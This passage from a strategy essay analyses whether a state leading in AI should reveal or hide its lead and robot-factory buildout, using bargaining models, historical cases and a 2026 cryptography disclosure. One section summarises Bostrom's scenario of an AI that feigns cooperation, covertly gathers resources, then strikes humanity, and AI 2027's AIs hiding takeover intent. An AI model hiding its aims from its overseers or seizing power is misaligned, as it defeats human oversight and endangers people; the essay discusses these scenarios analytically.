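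*δM*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)]

*B* is the present value of the whole stream, *M*₁ and *M*₂ are what each state can expect to get by fighting, and *δ* is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. The left side is how much the rising state's fighting position improves in one period. The right side is what the two states save by staying at peace. If the improvement exceeds the saving, the rising state can't credibly offer its rival enough to prevent an attack.

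Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and *δ* is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war would destroy 20% of it, and the rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war now. So the declining state can expect 0.6 × 0.8 × 10, or 4.8, from attacking immediately.

In a fast shift, the rising state's chance of winning jumps to 80% next year. It could then get 6.4 by fighting and would accept no less, which leaves 3.6 for the declining state. The most the rising state can credibly offer today is all of this year's benefits plus that remainder, discounted, or 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24, which is less than the declining state can get by attacking.

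In a slow shift, the rising state's chance of winning reaches the same 80%, but over ten years, at four percentage points a year. Next year it could get only 3.52 by fighting, so it can credibly offer up to 6.83 today. That is well above 4.8, and a peaceful bargain also remains possible in every later year.

The slow shift is safer because the declining state collects years of concessions on the way down. Those years matter less to a state that values the distant future almost as much as the present. For very patient states, Powell's condition reduces to

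Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the stronger state's chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys. If *d* is 20%, a rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. Spreading the rise over a few years does not help when states are this patient.

### What doubling times do to the temptation

The same reasoning applies to robot factories. Suppose the leader and its rival begin with equal industries, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined industry. If the leader's industry grows eightfold while the rival's stays the same size, the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 89%. With the same values for *δ* and *d*, the rival can expect 4 from attacking at the start.

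| Leader's doubling time | Best credible settlement for the rival | Better choice for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.8 | Settle |
| 6.5 months | 4.0 | About equal |
| 1 month | 3.1 | Attack |

In this example, a leader could therefore race openly without provoking an attack if its factories double every year, but not if they double every month. How destructive a war would be matters even more than the doubling time. If war would destroy more than about 28% of what the two sides are fighting over, the rival is better off settling, however fast the leader grows. A nuclear war would destroy much more than that, so a nuclear-armed rival should attack another nuclear power only if it expects to keep the fighting limited.

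The rival might also attack because maintaining a defense is expensive. Powell points out that a state may prefer a war to paying for an adequate defense forever. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the most favorable moment. Eisenhower never started that war, but a state that had to match a neighbor's drone fleet every time the fleet doubled would face a similar problem.

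### The Two-Ocean Navy and Pearl Harbor

In July 1940, the US Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which provided for a 70% increase in the navy's tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers, 6 battleships and 115 destroyers, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). Most of the ships would take years to build, so Japan had plenty of warning that it would face a fleet it couldn't match, and it attacked Pearl Harbor 17 months after the act passed.

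Japanese planners made a fairly accurate forecast of what the American program would do to them, leaving out any losses in battle:

| Year | Japanese tonnage as a percentage of American | Japan's share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | 41% |
| 1942 | 65% | 39% |
| 1943 | 50% | 33% |
| 1944 | 30% | 23% |

In late 1941, Japan had ten aircraft carriers in the Pacific to America's three. A month before Pearl Harbor, Japan's army chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, warned that the balance of arms would get steadily worse for Japan, especially in aircraft. For leaders who thought war was inevitable, this was a reason to start it soon.

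Historians disagree about how much the shipbuilding mattered. H. P. Willmott thought the act doomed the Japanese navy to second-class status as surely as a disastrous battle would have. Record gives more weight to Japanese pride and to American economic pressure. After Japan occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. He meant to let some oil through, but officials who wanted a harder policy refused every license, which cut off about 80% of Japan's supply. Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use, and less if it went to war.

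The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders decided instead to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which they expected would bring the United States into the war. In Record's account, the embargo made Japan consider preventive war. The fleet ratios help explain why Japan attacked in 1941 rather than later.

Powell's condition gives some support to this view. If Japan's share of naval tonnage is a rough guide to its chance of winning, that chance was due to fall by 18 percentage points in three years. Even for a very patient state, a fall of that size justifies war only if the war would destroy less than about 15% of what is at stake. Losing its oil threatened Japan with a much bigger fall, since a fleet can hardly fight without fuel. But tonnage is a crude measure, and Japanese leaders did not reason only about odds. Admiral Osami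 Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said that Japan should go down fighting rather than surrender.

Japan's attack in 1941 did not stop the American naval buildout. During the war the United States built 8,812 naval vessels and Japan built 589. A leader with enough industry can therefore survive an attack and finish its buildout, though the United States also had to fight a terrible war. An AI leader should probably worry most about combining an open race with economic denial. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and if it also announced a rapid industrial buildout, China would have both of the motives for attacking that Japan had in 1941.

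### Attacks on suspicion

A rival may attack a program that it only suspects, so hiding a program does not remove the danger. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, such as nuclear programs, rather than from ordinary economic growth. If rivals could see every investment, they could usually deter dangerous ones by threatening war. But a state that can invest unseen may hope to finish before anyone can object, and because its rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence.

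Suppose a rival would lose 50 if a secret program succeeded, but only 10 by launching an attack that reliably stopped it. On average, the rival does better by attacking whenever it thinks the chance that the program exists is above 20%. If the chance is 25%, it attacks, and three times out of four there is no program. If it would lose only 5 by attacking, the threshold would fall to 10%. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming.

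Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States accused Iraq of hiding weapons of mass destruction and reviving its nuclear program. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on March 7 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the program. His report did little to reassure the American government, partly because Iraq had hidden a large nuclear program from inspectors in the 1980s. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended that program in 1991.

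The war had other causes besides suspicion. Many American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 made them much less willing to tolerate risks. But the case shows that a state can be invaded over a program it doesn't have. An AI leader that hid its lead would run a similar risk, and so might a country that had no lead but couldn't prove it.

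Debs and Monteiro also give a leader little reason to think openness is safe. In their model, visible investments lead to peace because states give them up under threat. A leader in an open race keeps investing in full view, so it has to hope its rivals would rather accept the shift in power than fight.

### Sabotage before the AI is finished

The best-known prediction that rivals would attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that no major power would let another gain sole control of superintelligence. A leader that succeeded could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before either could happen. The paper calls this situation Mutual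 Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. It begins with spying and covert interference with an AI's training, then moves to open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants. Missile strikes come next, although they think these would probably be unnecessary. The top of the ladder is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. The leader could build its data centers underground to protect them, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. They argue that if every state understands this, none will make an open bid for dominance.

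MAIM works only if the attacker can see the AI project itself. A rival that waits until robot factories appear is too late, because the leader already has the AI that the rival wanted to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues think a national project to build superintelligence in the desert would be easy to spot by satellite, though the images would not reveal how capable its AI was.

Most of the strongest objections concern this problem. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that the red lines are unclear and that states couldn't monitor them. It also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state from making progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that nuclear deterrence depends on a state knowing who attacked it and being able to retaliate, which might not be true of AI sabotage. Modern War Institute's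 *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

These are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would reliably prevent a race, but they are less comforting for a leader that plans to reveal its lead. If rivals hold back mainly because they can't tell how advanced the leader's AI is, an announcement gives them the missing evidence. The leader would be safer waiting to announce until its AI was finished and copied to many places, because sabotaging one project could no longer undo it then.

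Another objection is that sabotage would look like aggression. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM, quotes Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who called the threat "unilateral and coercive". The article replies that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defense. It also concedes that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though it predicts that norms will change. Until they do, a leader whose data centers were attacked would probably feel entitled to retaliate, and other countries might agree. A rival that expected retaliation would have more reason not to attack.

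### Whether gains come gradually

The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which one country leads in AI and another is permanently behind. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the laggard would lose more by attacking than by living with its position. The laggard has a much stronger reason to attack first if a small lead suddenly turns into decisive superiority. The paper also describes an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas such as hacking and ordinary in others.

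This is close to Powell's argument about fast and slow shifts, but the attacker has to see something different in each case. In a gradual shift, the leader would build visibly for years, and the rival could judge its position from the number of factories. A sudden shift might happen inside a data center, and Pruet and colleagues note that outsiders might have essentially no way to see discoveries made in a small data center. The rival would therefore have the least evidence when it most wanted to attack, and would have to act on suspicion or on what the leader had told it.

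*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, concludes that secrecy and the commitment problem both create a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence, and that the commitment problem is more serious. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to that scenario, gives an example in which everyone knows that the United States will have superintelligence three months before China. China might then consider striking American data centers, but it might also seek a deal, perhaps for a joint international project.

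Past cases are somewhat reassuring. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking first, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes. The United States did not attack, although it had the kind of closing window that the theory describes. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could respond with nuclear weapons. If the United States or China led in AI, it could respond that way, which makes missile strikes on its data centers much less likely than spying and deniable sabotage.

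### Attacking the factories

In the robot-factory case the leader already has its AI, so an attacker would have to go after the buildout. This is a different kind of attack:

| | Attack on the AI project | Attack on the buildout |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has to see | Progress in research and training | Factories, power supplies and parts |
| When it has to act | Before the AI is finished and copied | Before too many factories exist |
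| What survives | Published methods and stolen or saved copies | The AI and its factory designs |
| What the leader's announcement adds | How advanced the AI is | What the factories are for |

An attack that destroys half of the leader's factories sets it back one doubling time, and one that destroys three quarters sets it back two. If capacity doubles every 12 months, losing half sets the leader back 12 months, the same as hiding for 24 months at half its normal growth rate. So if the leader cared only about growth and hiding were certain to prevent the attack, it should hide only if the chance of losing half its factories were close to 100%, or the chance of losing three quarters were above 50%.

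The same attack sets a leader with one-month doublings back only a month, provided its suppliers and power plants survive. Faster growth makes the rival more eager to attack but makes a single strike less useful. A rival that understood this would either attack very early, while a few sites held most of the capacity, or wage a war, attacking for as long as it could. To attack early, it would have to recognize the program before it had grown much.

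Growth is also the wrong measure if the attack leads to a wider conflict, because a 1% chance of nuclear war could outweigh any plausible gain from finishing a year earlier. The fifth premise is therefore most credible for a buildout that takes years, against a nuclear-armed rival that can still trade and has time to build its own factories. It is least credible when the leader announces that it expects to win within months.

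### What could make revealing safer

A leader could reveal its lead and promise to limit how fast it converts. In the example with equal industries, it would need to keep its doubling time above about six and a half months. This might calm a rival, but a leader that could double every three months would be giving up more than half of its growth rate, and openness was supposed to avoid that kind of slowdown. The rival would also know from the start that the leader could abandon the limit once it was strong enough to ignore complaints.

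Inspection would help the rival notice a broken promise sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. They suggest that AI inspectors could check a data center's code and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets. Inspectors could count factories fairly easily, but they might miss a small research site, and what they saw could help the rival copy the leader or choose targets. Inspectors' reports also did not prevent the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose joint off-switches that would let states stop one another's projects, but the leader would have to trust its rival not to use the off-switch as a weapon.

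The leader might also offer its rival a fixed share of the robots, or of the wealth they produced. This runs into the commitment problem if most of the payments come later, since the leader could stop paying. It would do better to hand over things that keep their value whatever it does next, such as factories or chips, in small batches. Powell's analysis of bargaining over strategic territory suggests why small batches would help. A series of small concessions can keep the peace, but a single one that shifts power abruptly, such as giving up a vital mountain pass, can lead to war. Handing over the AI itself would be more like giving up the mountain pass, because one copy could give the rival the whole capability.

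Finally, a rival has less to fear from the leader's factories if its nuclear weapons would survive any attack. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles provide much of this security today because they are hard to find, but AI could weaken it. Pruet and colleagues consider a case in which, by 2030, AI has made research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate, and the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. The leader could promise not to use its AI to hunt submarines, but nobody could inspect every laboratory where the AI might do that work.

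## Concealing first and revealing later

Besides using promises and inspections, a leader can lower the risk of revealing its lead by choosing which work to do before rivals find out. The timing model treated all of a leader's work as equally visible, but building a factory leaves a large footprint and designing one leaves almost none. A leader that designs first and builds last might stay hidden for much of a project without slowing down.

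### Bostrom's two phases

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known sequence of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI rather than a state does the hiding. Once the AI has improved itself far beyond human ability, it begins a covert preparation phase, in which it makes a long-term plan, appears cooperative to the people running it, and acquires money and computing power. The overt implementation phase starts when the AI is strong enough not to need secrecy. Bostrom suggests that this phase might begin with a sudden strike on humanity, using weapons the AI has already put in place.

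Both phases rest on demanding assumptions. In the covert phase, all the necessary preparation has to stay below the detection threshold, and the people watching the AI must fail to work out what it wants. In the overt phase, the AI has to finish before anyone can decide on a response and carry it out. Bostrom's examples include self-replicating weapons, such as engineered organisms or tiny machines. The AI could start with a very small, easily hidden stock that could then spread quickly.

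A state would find the covert phase easier than Bostrom's AI would, since it owns its data centers and can tell its own staff what they are working on. It would find the overt phase harder, because robot factories take months or years to multiply. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs avoid this problem by building the robot economy openly, with their governments' support, and concealing only that they intend to take over. They attack with biological weapons in 2030, after the robot economy is built.

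### Starting each task as late as possible

*Timely exposure of a secret project* (Hermans, Hamers and colleagues, 2018) models the order of work as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker schedules a project's activities to stay undiscovered for as long as possible. The defender, such as a security service trying to stop a terrorist plot, chooses which activities to watch to discover the project as early as possible. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

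They prove that starting every activity as late as the finishing date allows is a dominant strategy for the attacker, meaning that it is at least as good as any other whatever the defender does. A defender can't observe an activity that hasn't begun, so postponing one that has time to spare may delay its discovery and can't make it happen sooner.

Suppose a leader wants a large fleet of drones by month 36. It needs 18 months to design the drones and their factory, 12 months to build the factory and six months to make the drones. The power supply and materials aren't needed until production starts in month 30. The table assumes that a rival watching a task either detects it as it begins or misses it completely, and the chances of detection are invented. The last two columns apply to a leader that starts each task as late as possible.

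| Task | Length | Earliest start | Latest start | Chance of detection if watched | Warning if detected | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the drones and factory | 18 months | Month 0 | Month 0 | 5% | 36 months | 1.8 months |
| Expand the power supply | 18 months | Month 0 | Month 12 | 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
| Build the factory | 12 months | Month 18 | Month 18 | 80% | 18 months | 14.4 months |
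| Stockpile materials | 6 months | Month 0 | Month 24 | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Make the drones | 6 months | Month 30 | Month 30 | 100% | 6 months | 6 months |

If the leader starts everything as early as possible, the rival could notice the new power lines in month 0, whereas starting everything as late as possible delays the first conspicuous work until month 12. The drones are ready in month 36 either way, so starting late removes up to a year of warning without slowing the conversion.

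The result also helps the defender, which can assume a late start and work backward from the finishing date. It then has to balance how early each task begins against how easy it is to detect. In the example, a defender that could watch only one task would get the most warning, on average, from the factory site. But if it needed 20 months to respond, it should watch the power supply, because it would detect the factory too late. Hermans and colleagues use a detailed example of a nuclear weapons project to show that getting this balance right can greatly reduce the harm.

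The benefit of watching one task also depends on what else the rival watches. Watching only the power supply gives an average warning of 12 months, and watching only the stockpile gives 6. Watching both gives only 15, because half the time the rival already knows about the project from the power supply. Hermans and colleagues measure each task's contribution with cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. A standard method averages what each task adds when the rival watches it first and what it adds when watched second. By this method, the power supply accounts for 10.5 of the 15 months and the stockpile for 4.5.

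### Why visible work can't always wait

The late-start result weakens the second premise of the argument for an open race, that hiding a footprint slows the leader down. If a leader could fit all its visible work into less time than its rival needs to respond, it could be fast and effectively secret. Preparation can help, as it did when Britain stockpiled materials in advance for the *Dreadnought*.

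Some visible work takes too long to leave until the end. In the drone example, if expanding the power supply took 30 months, that work would have to begin in month 0, along with the design. Rivals can find out how long power plants and similar equipment usually take to build, so these are good items to watch.

Starting late is even harder with robot factories that build more robot factories, because each doubling depends on the previous one and the schedule has no slack. A leader that waited a year before building would finish a year late. To finish in month 36 anyway, it would have to double its capacity every eight months instead of every 12. Starting late therefore works much better for a single large project, such as a fleet of drones, than for an industry that has to grow from a small base.

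Starting late also leaves no room for delays. Suppose each of the five tasks in the drone example has an independent 20% chance of running a few months late. If the leader starts early, delays to the power supply and stockpile don't matter, and the chance that the drones arrive late is 49%. If it starts everything as late as possible, any delay holds up the whole project, and the chance rises to 67%.

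Testing is often the most visible part of a weapons program, so anyone hiding a program is tempted to postpone it. But late testing leaves engineers little time to fix the faults they find. Soldiers also need time to learn how to use a new weapon. Mahnken's example is the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that France developed in great secrecy in the 1860s. The secrecy gave the army few chances to work out how best to use the gun, which had little effect on the Franco-Prussian War.

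Finally, a surge of visible work is easier to recognize but can still give a rival less warning. In the earlier example of a rival tracking purchases of machine parts, an increase of one standard deviation took about 14 months to detect. If the leader kept its purchases at that level for 18 months, the rival would notice about four months before they ended. If the leader bought the same parts in three months, the signal would be six times as strong and the rival would probably notice in the first month, about two months before the end. A surge also makes the shift in power more sudden, which in Powell's model gives the rival a stronger reason to attack.

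### German rearmament

Germany rearmed between the world wars in roughly this order. The Treaty of Versailles allowed it an army of at most 100,000 men and no air force, tanks or submarines. During the 1920s, the army broke the treaty mainly in ways that left few visible signs. It kept its banned general staff under another name, and with Soviet help it trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan. The national airline, Luft Hansa, flew aircraft similar to military ones, which gave German manufacturers and pilots practice.

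Germany's secret rearmament produced designs and trained officers but few weapons. A secret program adopted in 1928 provided 350 million Reichsmarks to equip an emergency army of 16 divisions. In the spring of 1931, the army had only ten tanks, and it was still testing all of them. The armed forces' budget for 1939 was 19 billion Reichsmarks, more than 50 times the cost of the 1928 program. The slow start was due partly to secrecy and partly to a shortage of money.

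Hitler took power in January 1933 and expanded rearmament so quickly that it became hard to hide. In the second week of March 1935, Germany revealed that it had an air force. On March 16 Hitler reintroduced conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. He had left conscription, the most visible step, until late because no government can secretly call up hundreds of thousands of men.

The announcements did not surprise other governments much. In December 1926 the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann had condemned the German army's secret work with the Soviet Union in a speech to parliament. Allied inspectors had reported many violations before they left Germany in early 1927. On March 4, 1935, the British government published a paper that cited German rearmament as a reason to spend more on defense. Rivals were less certain about the size of the German forces. Later that month, Hitler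 exaggerated when he told visiting British ministers that his air force had already caught up with Britain's.

Britain, France and Italy condemned the announcements at a conference in Stresa in April. France signed a pact with the Soviet Union in May, and Britain sped up the expansion of its air force. But nobody used force, and in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35% the size of Britain's.

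Germany had good reason to hide its rearmament at first, since French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations and could have returned. By 1935 its rivals were much less willing to act. The open phase lasted four and a half years before the war began, ample time for them to respond. The case supports doing the quiet work first, but it is weak evidence that secrecy kept the rivals from intervening, because they had recognized the program years earlier and decided not to stop it.

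Even the 1935 announcements left a lot out. Germany hid much of its rearmament spending from other countries by paying with promissory notes from a shell company. By 1938 the company had issued notes worth over 12 billion Reichsmarks.

### Revealing that a capability exists

Mahnken separates the moment when a state unveils a program from the moment when a rival compromises it by learning in detail how it works. He recommends weighing five considerations before a state reveals a capability:

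- how much the rival thinks it would change the military balance
- how the rival's bureaucracy would react
- how quickly the rival could counter it
- how much effort that would take
- how soon the state could make its next advance

The last consideration may favor AI leaders. A leader whose AI is already designing a better robot factory loses less when a rival copies the current one. But revealing a breakthrough is much riskier for a leader that has nothing to follow it.

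China followed a similar sequence with some of its missiles. According to Mahnken, it long concealed new weapons to avoid provoking a concerted response, then began to display them. In 2015 it paraded the DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile. By then the missile was developed enough to influence American planning, and the parade revealed little about how well it would work.

Mahnken also points out that a state with a record of hiding weapons and then revealing them may get a reputation for having more hidden. This could make rivals cautious, but it could also invite an attack, as Iraq's reputation helped do in 2003.

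He thinks disclosure works better in peacetime than in a crisis, when a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict. Jensen and his coauthors are more optimistic about disclosure in a crisis. Whether it would work for an AI leader probably depends on what the leader has to reveal. A finished drone fleet could affect a crisis immediately, but a half-built chain of factories would mainly give the rival a reason to act before the factories were finished.

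### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers.

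Different groups learned different amounts:

| Audience | What it learned |
|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses the companies had found |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | That there was a new and valid discovery, through classified channels |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Enough to call the matter urgent, in a private briefing |
| The public | That some cryptography in use has weaknesses and the post-quantum standards do not share them |

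The companies did not tell the public which algorithms were weak, or how and exactly when they had found the weaknesses. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs and the government had been talking privately since the summer. An important secret therefore stayed out of public view for months.

Governments reacted with varying urgency. On December 2, three US agencies that deal with cybersecurity, ONCD, CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), said that the advances were not an immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Britain kept its existing deadline of 2030 for its highest-priority systems (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

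Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their work on breaking encryption at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to a Reuters report summarized in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). The agency was considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at important findings. A company that privately tells its government about a discovery may therefore lose some freedom to use it.

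It was difficult to tell people to protect themselves without giving clues about the danger. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, some of which are common on websites (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that the discovery might be a way to attack a widely used type of elliptic-curve cryptography without a quantum computer (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). In China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu Dingkun (2026) concluded from the plurals "companies" and "discoveries" in the American statements that there had been more than one breakthrough.

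These guesses did not settle the matter. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA, another widely used system, was also affected, but the press reported that its common 2,048-bit version was not broken. The withheld details therefore remained partly protected, but everyone else was left confused for a week. Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official reassuring people that nobody was draining their bank accounts.

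The case shows how quickly outsiders can learn from a partial disclosure. It is not an example of a leader hiding a conversion, because the companies wanted people to replace the weak cryptography. It also suggests that hiding their findings for much longer would have gained them little, since two companies had found weaknesses separately and a third might too. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work.

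### When someone else chooses the moment

A leader that reveals its own program can wait until the riskiest period is over, inform its allies first and decide which details to withhold. If a rival exposes the program, the leader may lose all of these advantages. The cryptography disclosure fell between these two cases. The companies and the government had discussed what to say, but rumors were already circulating, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

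Before the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev planned to put missiles in Cuba secretly and announce them in November 1962, after the American congressional elections. The United States discovered the sites in photographs in October, before all the missiles were ready. If Khrushchev had kept to his schedule, Kennedy would have faced a finished force and found a blockade much less useful.

The American photographs also gave Kennedy better evidence than a Soviet announcement would have. Rivals may dismiss a leader's own claims as a bluff, as they could have done with Hitler's boast about his air force, but they tend to believe photographs they have taken themselves. The Soviet government had said it was sending Cuba only defensive weapons, so the photographs showed that it had lied. Latin American governments backed the blockade.

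The longer a leader hides its program, the more likely it is to lose control of when the program is revealed. If the chance of exposure is 3% a month, a leader that plans to hide for six months has an 83% chance of choosing when to reveal its program. Over 18 months, the chance falls to 58%. A long covert phase is most dangerous when the leader's plan depends on finishing before anyone finds out, as Khrushchev's did. Germany could survive early exposure because its rivals were unwilling to act on what they knew.
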